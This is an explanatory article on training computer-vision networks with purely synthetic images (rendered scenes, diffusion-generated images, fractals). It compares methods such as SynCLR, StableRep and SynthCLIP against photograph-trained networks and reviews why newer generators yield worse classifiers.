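# Learning visual representations from purely synthetic images, and how closely they match brain activity

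## What is a purely synthetic image, and how are learned features tested?

Computer vision systems learn to interpret images from examples, which have mostly been photographs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over many passes through a large collection of photographs, until the network can name the objects in them or do a related task. Training on purely synthetic images follows the same procedure, except that a computer made every picture in the training set. The first question is whether a network trained this way works well on real photographs. If it does, the second is whether its inner activity resembles activity in the primate brain as closely as that of photograph-trained networks does. Neuroscientists already use photograph-trained networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to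 pictures.

Photographs are expensive to collect and label, carry human biases, and raise problems of privacy and usage rights. For these reasons, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) asked in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* whether vision research could train models without them. Synthetic images are also useful scientifically because an experimenter can change one property, such as the lighting, and keep the rest the same, which is hard to do with photographs.

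### Rendered, generated and procedural images

A rendered image is made by a graphics engine, the kind of software that draws video game scenes. The engine takes 3D models, lights and a virtual camera, and computes what that camera would record. In *ThreeDWorld*, Gan, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) made 1.3 million such images with a simulation platform of the same name. For each image, their program placed one of about 2,000 object models in a scene, picked the weather and time of day at random, and pointed a randomly positioned camera at the object. It first rendered the views at 32 by 32 pixels to discard badly composed ones, then rendered the rest at high quality. Because the program chose the object and its position, the correct label for every image was already known.

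ThreeDWorld lights its scenes with more than 100 panoramas that photographers shot at real places and at different times of day, and many of its 500 or so materials are scans of real ones. Scenes can also be rendered without photographs or scans. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) introduces Infinigen, a generator of natural scenes that uses no outside material. Its 182 smaller generators for trees, rocks, creatures, terrain and so on produce every shape and texture from random mathematical rules. Most of the rendered datasets in the paper's comparison use 3D models from elsewhere, such as the game Grand Theft Auto, professional designers or Google's scans of real objects. *SimpleProc* (2026) applies Infinigen's approach to the narrower task of recovering depth from several views of a scene, using a small set of rules instead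 of a library of 3D models.

A generated image is a sample from a trained generative model. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a caption, to produce an image. The same caption with different noise gives a different image. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) used such a system to build the training set for their method, SynCLR, in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*. A language model wrote 150 million captions, and Stable Diffusion generated four images for each, 600 million in all.

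Tian and colleagues describe this as learning without any real data. Their network was trained on no photographs, but Stable Diffusion, which generated its training images, had been trained on a great many. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues point out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) that Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, the English-language part of a web collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs (*LAION-5B*, 2022). They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that processing data can lose information but cannot add any. The generated images therefore cannot hold more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B itself does. They may hold it in a more useful form, since it is hard to find four different real photographs that fit one detailed caption. Tian and colleagues also seeded their captions with the class names of ImageNet,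 a standard photograph collection, and of several datasets on which they later tested the network, so the choice of what to generate already reflected the tests.

A procedural image needs only a short program, with no 3D models or trained generator. The best-known example is FractalDB, from *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021), which draws fractals with iterated function systems. Each system is a small set of rules that move a point (x, y) to (ax + by + e, cx + dy + f), and each rule has its own values for a through f. The program starts at some point, applies a randomly chosen rule, marks where the point lands, and repeats this from there thousands of times until the marks form an intricate shape. Each system defines one category, whose images are variations of its fractal, such as rotations. The standard set has 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, according to *Scaling Backwards*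 (2024). Baradad and colleagues also used simpler programs, including one that makes "dead leaves" images by dropping squares, circles and triangles at random positions until they cover the canvas.

These images are made without any photographs, but their designs draw on general knowledge of what the world looks like. FractalDB uses fractals because they resemble natural objects, and dead leaves images share some statistics with photographs.

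"Purely synthetic" is thus a matter of degree. Fractals and Infinigen's landscapes contain nothing from a camera, ThreeDWorld scenes take some of their lighting and surfaces from photographs, and the appearance of SynCLR images comes entirely from a model trained on photographs. If a network does well after training on images from such a model, photographs may still have been necessary, because the model learned from billions of them. The same success with fractals would be evidence that photographs were not necessary. Likewise, a close match to brain activity after training on the model's images would be weak evidence about whether a visual system needs experience of natural scenes.

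Researchers have no settled vocabulary for synthetic images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) uses "synthetic" for rendered images but not generated ones. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, use it mainly for the output of trained models and call data from explicit algorithms "procedural". *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) divides the field into procedural rendering, physical simulation and generative AI. Claims about "synthetic data" in different papers may therefore be about quite different images.

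### Networks, representations and training

A network processes an image in layers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as about 150,000 numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to them, producing a new list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights. The list that a layer produces for an image is the image's representation at that layer, and researchers call its entries features. Most vision networks have a backbone, which turns the image x into a representation φ(x), and a small head, which turns φ(x) into an answer. Dalhousie University's *Principles of Representation Learning* stresses that this split lets one backbone serve many tasks, each with its own head.

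Convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs) are both common backbones in this field. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so units in early layers respond to small areas and units in later layers respond to larger ones. The usual choice is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information across all patches in each layer. ViT-B/16 is the medium-sized version and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 patches.

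In supervised training each image has a label, and the weights change so as to raise the probability that the network assigns to the correct one. Self-supervised training uses no labels. The network solves an exercise that the images themselves supply, for instance filling in hidden patches. Another common exercise is contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of one image, say two different crops, and the network must give them similar representations and keep other images apart. If a is the representation of one copy and b₁, b₂, … are candidates, one of which is the other copy, the network's bet on candidate i is

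qᵢ = exp(a·bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(a·bⱼ/τ),

where a·bᵢ measures how similar the two vectors are and τ sets how sharply the bet favours the most similar candidate. Training raises q for the true partner. SynCLR widens the definition of a partner to all four images that share a caption.

Self-supervision lets a network train on pictures of nothing in particular, such as noise, for which no sensible label exists. It is also no longer a fallback for people without labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters using self-supervision, then used it unchanged for tasks such as object detection and segmentation, which marks out the objects in an image pixel by pixel.

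The usual benchmark for synthetic training is ImageNet, whose standard version, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.4 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The comparison network is trained on ImageNet, and the test very often uses held-out ImageNet photographs, which gives that network an advantage. Baradad and colleagues therefore added a second comparison network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. This separates the benefit of training on photographs in general from the benefit of training on photographs that resemble the test.

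### Linear probing and fine-tuning

Researchers train networks on fractals to learn useful features, not to recognise fractals. They test those features on a downstream task with real photographs, for example by linear probing.

1. Train the network on the synthetic images, remove its head, and freeze every remaining weight.
2. Pass the labelled photographs of the downstream task through the frozen network and record φ(x) for each.
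3. Train a linear classifier on these recordings. It gives each class k a score wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and only wₖ and bₖ change.
4. On photographs that the classifier has not met, count how often the highest score belongs to the correct class. This share is the top-1 accuracy.

*A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for example, trains the linear layer for 10 passes over ImageNet at several learning rates and reports the best result. ViT-B/16 represents an image with 768 features, so a linear classifier for 1,000 classes has 769,000 trainable parameters, while the backbone's parameters, about 86 million, stay fixed. Fine-tuning also starts with a new linear layer on top of the backbone, but it then trains all the weights.

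The frozen test is stricter than fine-tuning because a linear classifier can weigh and add features but cannot build new ones. If the network learned nothing from the synthetic images that distinguishes a wolf from a husky, the probe cannot make up for it. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the backbone using photographs from the downstream task. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) uses linear probing for this reason, since full fine-tuning can mask a failure to learn good features. The probe still relies on labelled photographs in step 3, however. Some of the score also comes from the network's structure, so careful studies report an untrained baseline, which is the score of the same network with random weights.

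A linear classifier can underestimate learned features, because features can be useful without being arranged so that a weighted sum separates the classes. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), a supervised ImageNet network averaged 65.6% across the benchmark's tasks with fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear classifier. The ranking of methods also changed. Part of an image-generating network beat two self-supervised methods under the linear test but clearly lost to both after fine-tuning.

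Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, report a more favorable result for linear probing. Across 26 self-supervised models, linear probing on ImageNet was on average the best predictor of how the models would rank on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A short fine-tuning run on 10% of the ImageNet labels or fewer was a better predictor of rankings after fine-tuning. All 26 models had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it is unclear whether the finding holds for networks trained on fractals or renders. Linear probing measures what a network learned from the synthetic images, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point they gave it. Tian and colleagues report both tests, Baradad and colleagues report a linear test, and Gan and colleagues report fine-tuning, so their percentages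 cannot all be compared directly.

### The domain gap

The strictest test uses no real photographs until the final evaluation. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class, and tested them directly on real ImageNet photographs. They also used generated images to choose which version of each classifier to keep. They compared the results with those of a classifier of the same design trained on the same number of real photographs.

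The domain gap is the accuracy that such a classifier loses because its training images differ from the real test images. It arises because a network learns whatever separates the classes in its training set, including regularities that hold only there. For example, if a renderer gives every metal object the same clean shine, the network can learn to recognise kettles by that shine and then fail on a photograph of a scratched, dusty kettle. The training set may also lack whole kinds of scene, which making single images more realistic would not fix. One remedy, domain randomisation, leaves the images unrealistic but varies lighting and other conditions so widely that a photograph falls within the range. Baradad and colleagues regard their noise images as an extreme case of this approach.

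### The power spectrum of natural images

Some differences between synthetic and natural images are visible only in statistics, and one statistic comes up repeatedly in this field. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that cross the picture once or twice to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The spatial frequency f says how tightly packed a wave is. In a photograph of a tree, low frequencies carry the dark mass of the crown against the sky, and high frequencies carry the edges of leaves and the grain of the bark. The power spectrum S(f) records how strongly each frequency contributes, and for natural images it follows, roughly, a power law:

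S(f) ∝ f^(−α)

*Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images* (Simoncelli, 2005) reports that the exponent α is typically near 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Some papers plot amplitude, the square root of power, which gives an exponent near 1. As α decreases, images go from smooth and blurry to finely detailed, and at α = 0 they look like the static of an untuned television. Television engineers first noticed the law in the 1950s, according to *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images*.

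Simoncelli shows that if photographs have the same statistics whether one zooms in or out, their spectrum must be a power law, because no other function keeps its shape when its frequency axis is stretched. A two-dimensional image has more fine wave patterns than coarse ones, in proportion to their frequency f. When α = 2, this increase exactly offsets the falling power, so every doubling of frequency contributes the same total power.

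A program can imitate this by filling an image with random waves and scaling each one to the strength the law gives. Baradad and colleagues made one of their procedural datasets in a similar way, with separate random exponents between 0.5 and 3.5 for the horizontal and vertical directions. Such an image has a photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail but not its edges or objects, because those depend on how the waves line up, which the power spectrum does not capture. One that Simoncelli drew with α = 2 looked like clouds.

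## Can images from a generative model replace photographs?

Unlike a program that draws random waves, a text-to-image model can produce pictures of almost any object on request, each with a matching caption, so it is the most direct candidate for replacing photographs. In *StableRep*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that Stable Diffusion generated from real web captions. Later that year, the group developed SynCLR, which used synthetic captions as well as synthetic images, so no picture or sentence from the web went directly into the training set.

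### From a list of words to 600 million images

SynCLR begins with a list of words that Tian and colleagues compiled from the class names of ImageNet-1k, about 13,000 frequent classes from the larger ImageNet-21k, and the names of scenes, aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, foods and textures in other datasets. Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote captions for these words. Each prompt contained three worked examples and ended with a new word. Some examples paired a word with a caption. Others added a setting, such as "tiger, forest" with a caption about two tigers running in the forest, or a position, such as "in front of".

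Pairing objects with random settings produces combinations such as a blue whale in a football field, which Stable Diffusion probably draws badly because its training captions contained little like them. In a smaller trial with 10 million captions, Llama combined ImageNet objects with random places, and a network trained on the resulting images reached 77.6% in linear probing on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 78.2% when GPT-4, a stronger language model, suggested plausible settings for the objects, and to 78.8% with the full recipe. Real captions from the web gave 77.1%, slightly below all three results from invented captions.

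Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated the four images for each caption. This is the compute-intensive step. In the StableRep experiments, generating an image took about 0.8 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, a single A100 would need about 15 years to generate SynCLR's 600 million images.

### The guidance scale

A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the caption steers the generator. At each step of generation, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise to remove from the unfinished image z twice, once with the caption t and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates using the guidance scale w:

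ε̃ = w·ε(t, z) + (1 − w)·ε(z) = ε(z) + w·[ε(t, z) − ε(z)]

The term in brackets is the difference the caption makes. At w = 1 the program uses the captioned estimate unchanged, and at w = 7.5 it multiplies the caption's effect by 7.5. Higher values of w give clearer pictures that fit the caption better but are less varied. At low values, some pictures do not show what the caption describes.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off between fidelity and variety in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They generated 50 images for each ImageNet class and used an accurate classifier trained on photographs to measure recognisability, or how well it identified the intended class, and diversity, or how widely the images of a class spread in its feature space. For each setting, they also trained a new network on 1.3 million generated images and tested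 it directly on real ImageNet photographs.

| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.1% |
| 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.6% |

The images at scale 10 were the easiest to recognise, but the network trained on them performed worst, 21 points behind the one trained on images at scale 2.

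The best guidance scale depends on the training method. SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method, did best at about 8, probably because it never pairs different images generated from the same caption and so benefits more from clear images than from varied ones. StableRep pairs images that share a caption, and it did best at 2 or 3, where those images differ more. SynCLR uses 2.5.

### The multi-positive contrastive loss

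In StableRep and SynCLR each image has several correct partners, namely the other images with the same caption. The network's bet qᵢ on candidate i has the same formula as in ordinary contrastive learning. The target pᵢ is new. If M candidates share the caption of the anchor image a, then pᵢ = 1/M for each of them and pᵢ = 0 for all others. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

and it is lowest when the bets equal the targets.

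A toy batch has three images for each of two captions, one describing a golden retriever riding a bike and the other a golden retriever in a house made of sushi. One of the bike images is the anchor, and the other five images are the candidates. The table below lists made-up similarities between each candidate and the anchor. Dividing them by SynCLR's temperature, τ = 0.08, and taking exponentials gives numbers that add up to about 33,400. Each candidate's share of that total is q.

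| Candidate | Similarity a·b | a·b/τ | exp(a·b/τ) | Bet q | Target p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.659 | 0.5 |
| Bike 2 | 0.72 | 9 | 8,103 | 0.243 | 0.5 |
| Sushi 1 | 0.64 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Sushi 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 148 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Sushi 3 | 0.40 | 5 | 148 | 0.004 | 0 |

The loss is −(0.5 × ln 0.659 + 0.5 × ln 0.243) ≈ 0.92. The lowest possible value is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, reached when each bike image gets half of the bet. Training moves each candidate in proportion to p − q. It pulls the second bike image closer (+0.26) and pushes the first sushi image away (−0.09). It also pushes the first bike image away (−0.16), because that image already has more than its half of the bet. If both bike images end up at 0.80 and all three sushi images at 0.40, the loss falls to 0.70. Training therefore places all the images of a caption about equally close to one another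 and far from the rest. In SynCLR's smaller trials, a batch held 2,048 captions with four images each, so every image had three partners among some 8,000 candidates.

The caption-based loss defines a class more narrowly than ImageNet labels do and more broadly than SimCLR does. SimCLR would push the bike images apart, because it treats each image as its own class. Supervised training would put all six images in the golden retriever class, so the network could ignore the bike and the sushi. Tian and colleagues compared these three definitions on the same generated images, with the rest of the training matched. In linear probing on ImageNet, SimCLR reached 63.6%, supervised training 71.9% and the caption-based loss 75.3%.

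The full SynCLR method adds three techniques from earlier work on learning from photographs. A slowly updated copy of the network provides stable targets, extra small crops of each image must match the full-size ones, and the network must predict the features of hidden patches. Together they raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.8% in the smaller trials.

### Twenty million generated images against fifty million photographs

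StableRep's main contribution was using several images per caption. With a fixed budget of 2.7 million images, generating eight per caption scored about 5 points higher than generating one.

The StableRep experiments also include a cleaner comparison between generated images and photographs. Tian and colleagues generated one image from each of 2.7 million web captions and trained SimCLR on them. Linear probing on ImageNet gave an accuracy of 62.0%, against 60.4% for SimCLR trained on the photographs that came with those captions. The number of images, the captions and the training method were the same, so the generated images were at least as useful as these photographs. But the photographs were a weak baseline, since SimCLR trained on ImageNet's own photographs reached 74.3%.

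StableRep is best known for a comparison with CLIP, an OpenAI method that learns from photographs paired with captions. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Tian and colleagues added this language supervision to StableRep and trained it on 20 million synthetic images, two for each of 10 million captions from LAION. The resulting network was more accurate in linear probing than CLIP trained on 50 million real image-caption pairs.

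This comparison changes the training method as well as the images. StableRep's loss needs several images per caption, which a web collection does not provide, so part of the gain comes from a better training task that only generated images make possible. With CLIP's own method, generated images did worse than photographs. Using about 10 million captions, CLIP reached 70.3% when trained on photographs and 67.8% when trained on generated images, while StableRep reached 73.5%. Some of CLIP's drop probably came from images that did not fit their captions. For example, Stable Diffusion often produced a shark with an ordinary head when prompted for a hammerhead. The comparison is therefore good evidence for StableRep as a method, but weak evidence that a generated image is more useful for training than a photograph.

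### SynCLR against CLIP and DINOv2

For the final comparison, Tian and colleagues trained two networks on all 600 million images, a ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. They compared them with CLIP and with DINOv2, a self-supervised learner from Meta trained on 142 million selected photographs. The table gives top-1 accuracy in linear probing on ImageNet and on nine smaller datasets, including ones of aircraft, cars, flowers and pets. The last columns give segmentation scores for the fine-tuned networks on ADE20k, a dataset of scene photographs with a label for every pixel. The segmentation score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes.

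| Network | Training images | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ViT-L | Nine datasets, ViT-B | Nine datasets, ViT-L | ADE20k, ViT-B | ADE20k, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.7 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 57.7 |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 80.2 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 52.6 | not given |
| DINOv2 | 142 million photographs | 83.9 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 54.4 | 57.5 |

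On ImageNet, SynCLR matched CLIP and scored about 3 points below DINOv2. It matched DINOv2 on the smaller datasets and in segmentation. DINOv2 had an advantage because its two networks were trained to copy the outputs of a much larger one.

SynCLR also had an advantage because its word list contained class names from the test datasets. The researchers drew more often on the names from ImageNet, Food-101, Cars, Aircraft and Flowers. SynCLR's largest leads over CLIP were on aircraft (81.7% against 59.5% for ViT-B) and cars (93.8% against 86.7%). Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of captions mattered. When Tian and colleagues generated images from 400 million web captions instead, ViT-B fell from 80.7% to 78.9% on ImageNet and from 89.0% to 86.5% on the nine datasets. CLIP scored 85.7% there, so tailored captions explain most of SynCLR's lead on those datasets. The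 comparison with DINOv2 is fairer in this respect, since its developers also chose photographs that resembled these datasets.

Tian and colleagues then tested six datasets whose classes were not on the word list, including satellite images, German traffic signs and handwritten digits. With ViT-B networks, SynCLR averaged 77.6%, DINOv2 76.1% and CLIP 78.9%. CLIP's lead came from a single dataset, in which the task is to match photographs to one of 211 countries. Without it, SynCLR would average 88.9% and CLIP 88.0%. SynCLR's features are thus useful for concepts outside the word list, although with ViT-L networks CLIP led even without that dataset.

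### Photographs from the generator's own training set

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SynCLR's ViT-L reached 87.9%, compared with 87.1% for a ViT-L from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. This seems paradoxical because OpenCLIP's model was trained on LAION-2B, the collection Stable Diffusion had learned from, and the generated images cannot contain more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B does. Geng and colleagues point out that such comparisons change two things at once, because SynCLR's images are generated and aimed at the test classes, while OpenCLIP's are photographs from the web at large. The comparison lacks a control that uses photographs aimed at the same classes.

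Geng and colleagues built that control for five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. For each task they did the following.

1. They made a generated set as in SynCLR, with captions from a language model and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each image took its label from the class name in its caption.
2. They made a retrieved set by searching LAION-2B for photographs whose captions contained a class name, or whose CLIP vectors lay close to a description of the class.
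3. They kept the 30% of images in each class that CLIP judged to fit the class name best.
4. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 CLIP network, already trained on LAION-2B, on one set or the other. They then tested it by linear probing and by zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled photographs and picks the class whose description has the text vector closest to the image's vector.

Retrieved photographs matched or beat the same number of generated images on every task. The gap was widest on aircraft, where 139,000 generated images raised linear-probing accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% and the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 photographs. Adding more generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, cars and flowers. Adding generated aircraft images to the full set of retrieved photographs also gave worse results than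 the photographs alone.

The researchers suspected two faults in the generated images: visual artefacts such as blur, and wrong details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated A320s often had other arrangements. To separate the two faults, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. At moderate noise, the resulting images contain the generator's artefacts but keep the right number of engines. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the artefacts do harm. But networks trained on the treated photographs, even at half the maximum noise strength, were much better than networks trained on fully generated images, so the wrong details must also do harm. On ImageNet, where most classes differ more obviously, the artefacts mattered little until the noise was strong.

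This is the strongest evidence against replacing photographs, but it does not directly refute SynCLR. The CLIP network had already learned from LAION-2B before fine-tuning, while SynCLR trains a network from scratch. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that did train networks from scratch, in which adding retrieved photographs to a small set of real ones worked better than adding generated images. When the real set was all of ImageNet, the two worked equally well. The supply of photographs to retrieve is also limited. Searching two billion captions by class name left only 139,000 usable aircraft photographs, while a generator can always make more images. Retrieval is also impossible where the original photographs are private.

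### Accuracy as the training set grows

An unlimited supply of images is worth little if each further million teaches the network less. Fan and colleagues studied this with a power law that researchers had already found for photographs. If a network trains on D images, its test loss is roughly

L(D) ∝ D^(−k)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −k, so a larger k means the network gains more from extra data. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/k) times as many images, which is about 10 times as many for an illustrative k of 0.3 and about 100 times as many for k = 0.15.

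For supervised classifiers, the generated images followed this law from 125,000 to about 4 million images, but with a smaller k than real ImageNet photographs. Fan and colleagues tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale. Good choices made k much larger, but no combination matched photographs. Beyond 4 million images, the ViT-B networks improved more slowly than the law predicts, and using a larger ViT-L delayed this slowdown only until about 8 million.

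The researchers traced the weakness to particular classes. Adding generated images improved accuracy more for classes the generator drew recognisably, while diversity within a class made almost no difference. For some classes, accuracy improved even more with added generated images than with added photographs. For others, the generator kept drawing the wrong thing, so more images did not help. In out-of-distribution tests, training on large generated sets could beat training on ImageNet photographs, both on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. This is plausible because a generator can draw in many styles, while the ImageNet training set is almost all photographs.

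Fan and colleagues then trained CLIP on up to 371 million captions from LAION-400M, using the original photographs, generated images, or both. When they used both, they picked one of the two at random for each caption at each training step. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 15 datasets.

| Captions | Generated images | Photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
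| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Fan and colleagues say that generated images scale only slightly worse than photographs in CLIP training. But in their study, images generated from all 371 million captions gave an average of 48.8%, less than the 49.8% from 16 million photographs. Generated images helped most when added to a small set of photographs, and even that benefit had nearly vanished at the largest size.

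The captions in that study came from the web. In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on pairs in which both the image and the caption were synthetic. They took about 500,000 concepts from the dictionary database WordNet and from Wikipedia, which avoids SynCLR's problem of a word list built from the test datasets. A language model wrote several captions for each concept, and the researchers selected a subset in which common concepts did not crowd out rare ones. They compared the resulting model with CLIP trained on 8.8 million real pairs.

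| Training pairs | Linear probing, nine datasets | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 million real | 76.7% | 33.6% |
| 8.8 million synthetic | 71.7% | 18.5% |
| 30 million synthetic | 75.0% | 30.5% |

Across all five kinds of test in the study, synthetic training was 15% worse than real training at equal size and matched it at 30 million pairs, 3.4 times the size of the real set. That ratio is far better than the ratio of more than 20 in Fan and colleagues' largest run, but the real set here was much smaller than theirs, and some of the tests were more favourable to synthetic data.

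In both SynthCLIP and Geng and colleagues' aircraft experiment, generated images did much better in linear probing than in zero-shot classification. Geng and colleagues found that 15,000 photographs and 500,000 generated images gave about the same linear-probing accuracy, around 72%, but zero-shot accuracy was 39.5% with the photographs and 28.9% with the generated images. A network can still learn general features of aircraft from a generated "A320" with the wrong engines, and the linear probe, which is trained on labelled photographs, then connects those features to the right names. Zero-shot classification doesn't include this correction. Linear-probing results, including SynCLR's, therefore show that generated images can teach good general features, but they provide less evidence about whether the images are correct.

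SynthCLIP also shows where generated images are useful. CLIP trained on real pairs reached 44.2% on ten classes that a text search did not find in the real captions, while SynthCLIP, at the same size, reached 60.0%. After pre-training on the 30 million synthetic pairs, five more passes over the 8.8 million real pairs raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 37.9%, compared with 33.6% from real pairs alone.

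### Results from 2025 and 2026

The networks compared with SynCLR in these tables date from 2023 or earlier, and photograph-trained networks have grown much larger since. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, while SynCLR's ViT-L has about 300 million. SynCLR's tie with DINOv2 in 2023 therefore no longer puts it level with the best photograph-trained networks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found in 2026 that newer generators have not closed the gap between synthetic and real training images.

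In *Fake & Square*, Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2025) studied self-supervised learning on a much smaller scale than SynCLR. They generated a copy of ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with about 130,000 images. Networks trained on the copy alone learned useful features, but linear-probing accuracy rose as the share of real photographs grew. Adding the generated set to the real one raised the accuracy of one network, DeiT-S, from 79.4% to 81.9%, but that run also had twice as many training steps. With the same number of steps as the photograph-only run, it reached 79.0%, so the extra images brought no gain unless the network also trained for longer.

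In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR separately on 10,000 Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB and 10,000 web photographs. Linear probing scores over seven datasets averaged 37.7% for the generated images and 36.8% for the photographs, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. Both scores are low because the training sets are tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare at SynCLR's scale.

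The main experiment in that study uses generated images to supplement an existing training set. After each round of training, the program finds images with few close neighbours in the network's feature space, which means that the training set covers their kind poorly. It skips the most isolated 1%, since these are often faulty pictures, and a diffusion model then makes five variants of each selected image. On training sets of about 10,000 images, this raised linear-probing accuracy by 2.4 to 10.6 points. In one test, adding generated variants worked as well as restoring real photographs that the researchers had withheld (41.5% against 40.7%). The method still needs an initial collection, because each variant starts from an existing image.

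Medical imaging is a practical test, because privacy rules and rare diseases often make real images hard to obtain. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies that trained diagnostic algorithms on synthetic X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images. One common task is outlining an organ or a tumour, which is scored with the Dice score: twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. When algorithms trained on synthetic images alone, the Dice score was a median of 10.2% lower in relative terms than with real images, so a score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72. Adding synthetic images to real ones brought median gains of 4.3% in classification accuracy and 1.2% in the Dice score.

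These medical figures need some caution. Of the 160 studies, 119 used images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator than the diffusion models behind SynCLR, and only 28 used diffusion models. More than 80% of the studies did not fully report sample sizes and the spread of their results, so the reviewers could not calculate a pooled estimate. They judged only 60 studies to have a low risk of bias.

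## Why do better-looking generated images train worse networks?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images from newer generators were mostly worse at recognising real photographs, even though newer generators produce sharper, more realistic images that follow the prompt more closely.

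### Thirteen generators and one classifier

The study covers thirteen open generators released from 2022 to 2025. Each generated 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes from prompts that contained only the class name. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each set for 80 passes, then tested it on 50 real photographs per class and on new images from the same generator. Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy.

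| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
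| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The network trained on Qwen-Image's images classified 97.9% of new images from the same generator correctly, but very little of this accuracy carried over to photographs. Networks trained on photographs, however, recognised most generated images. A single generated image therefore usually looks like its class, and much of the problem must lie in the set as a whole. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trauma imaging, where classifiers trained on real images had higher recall on about 50 hand-picked generated images per method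 than on matched real ones.

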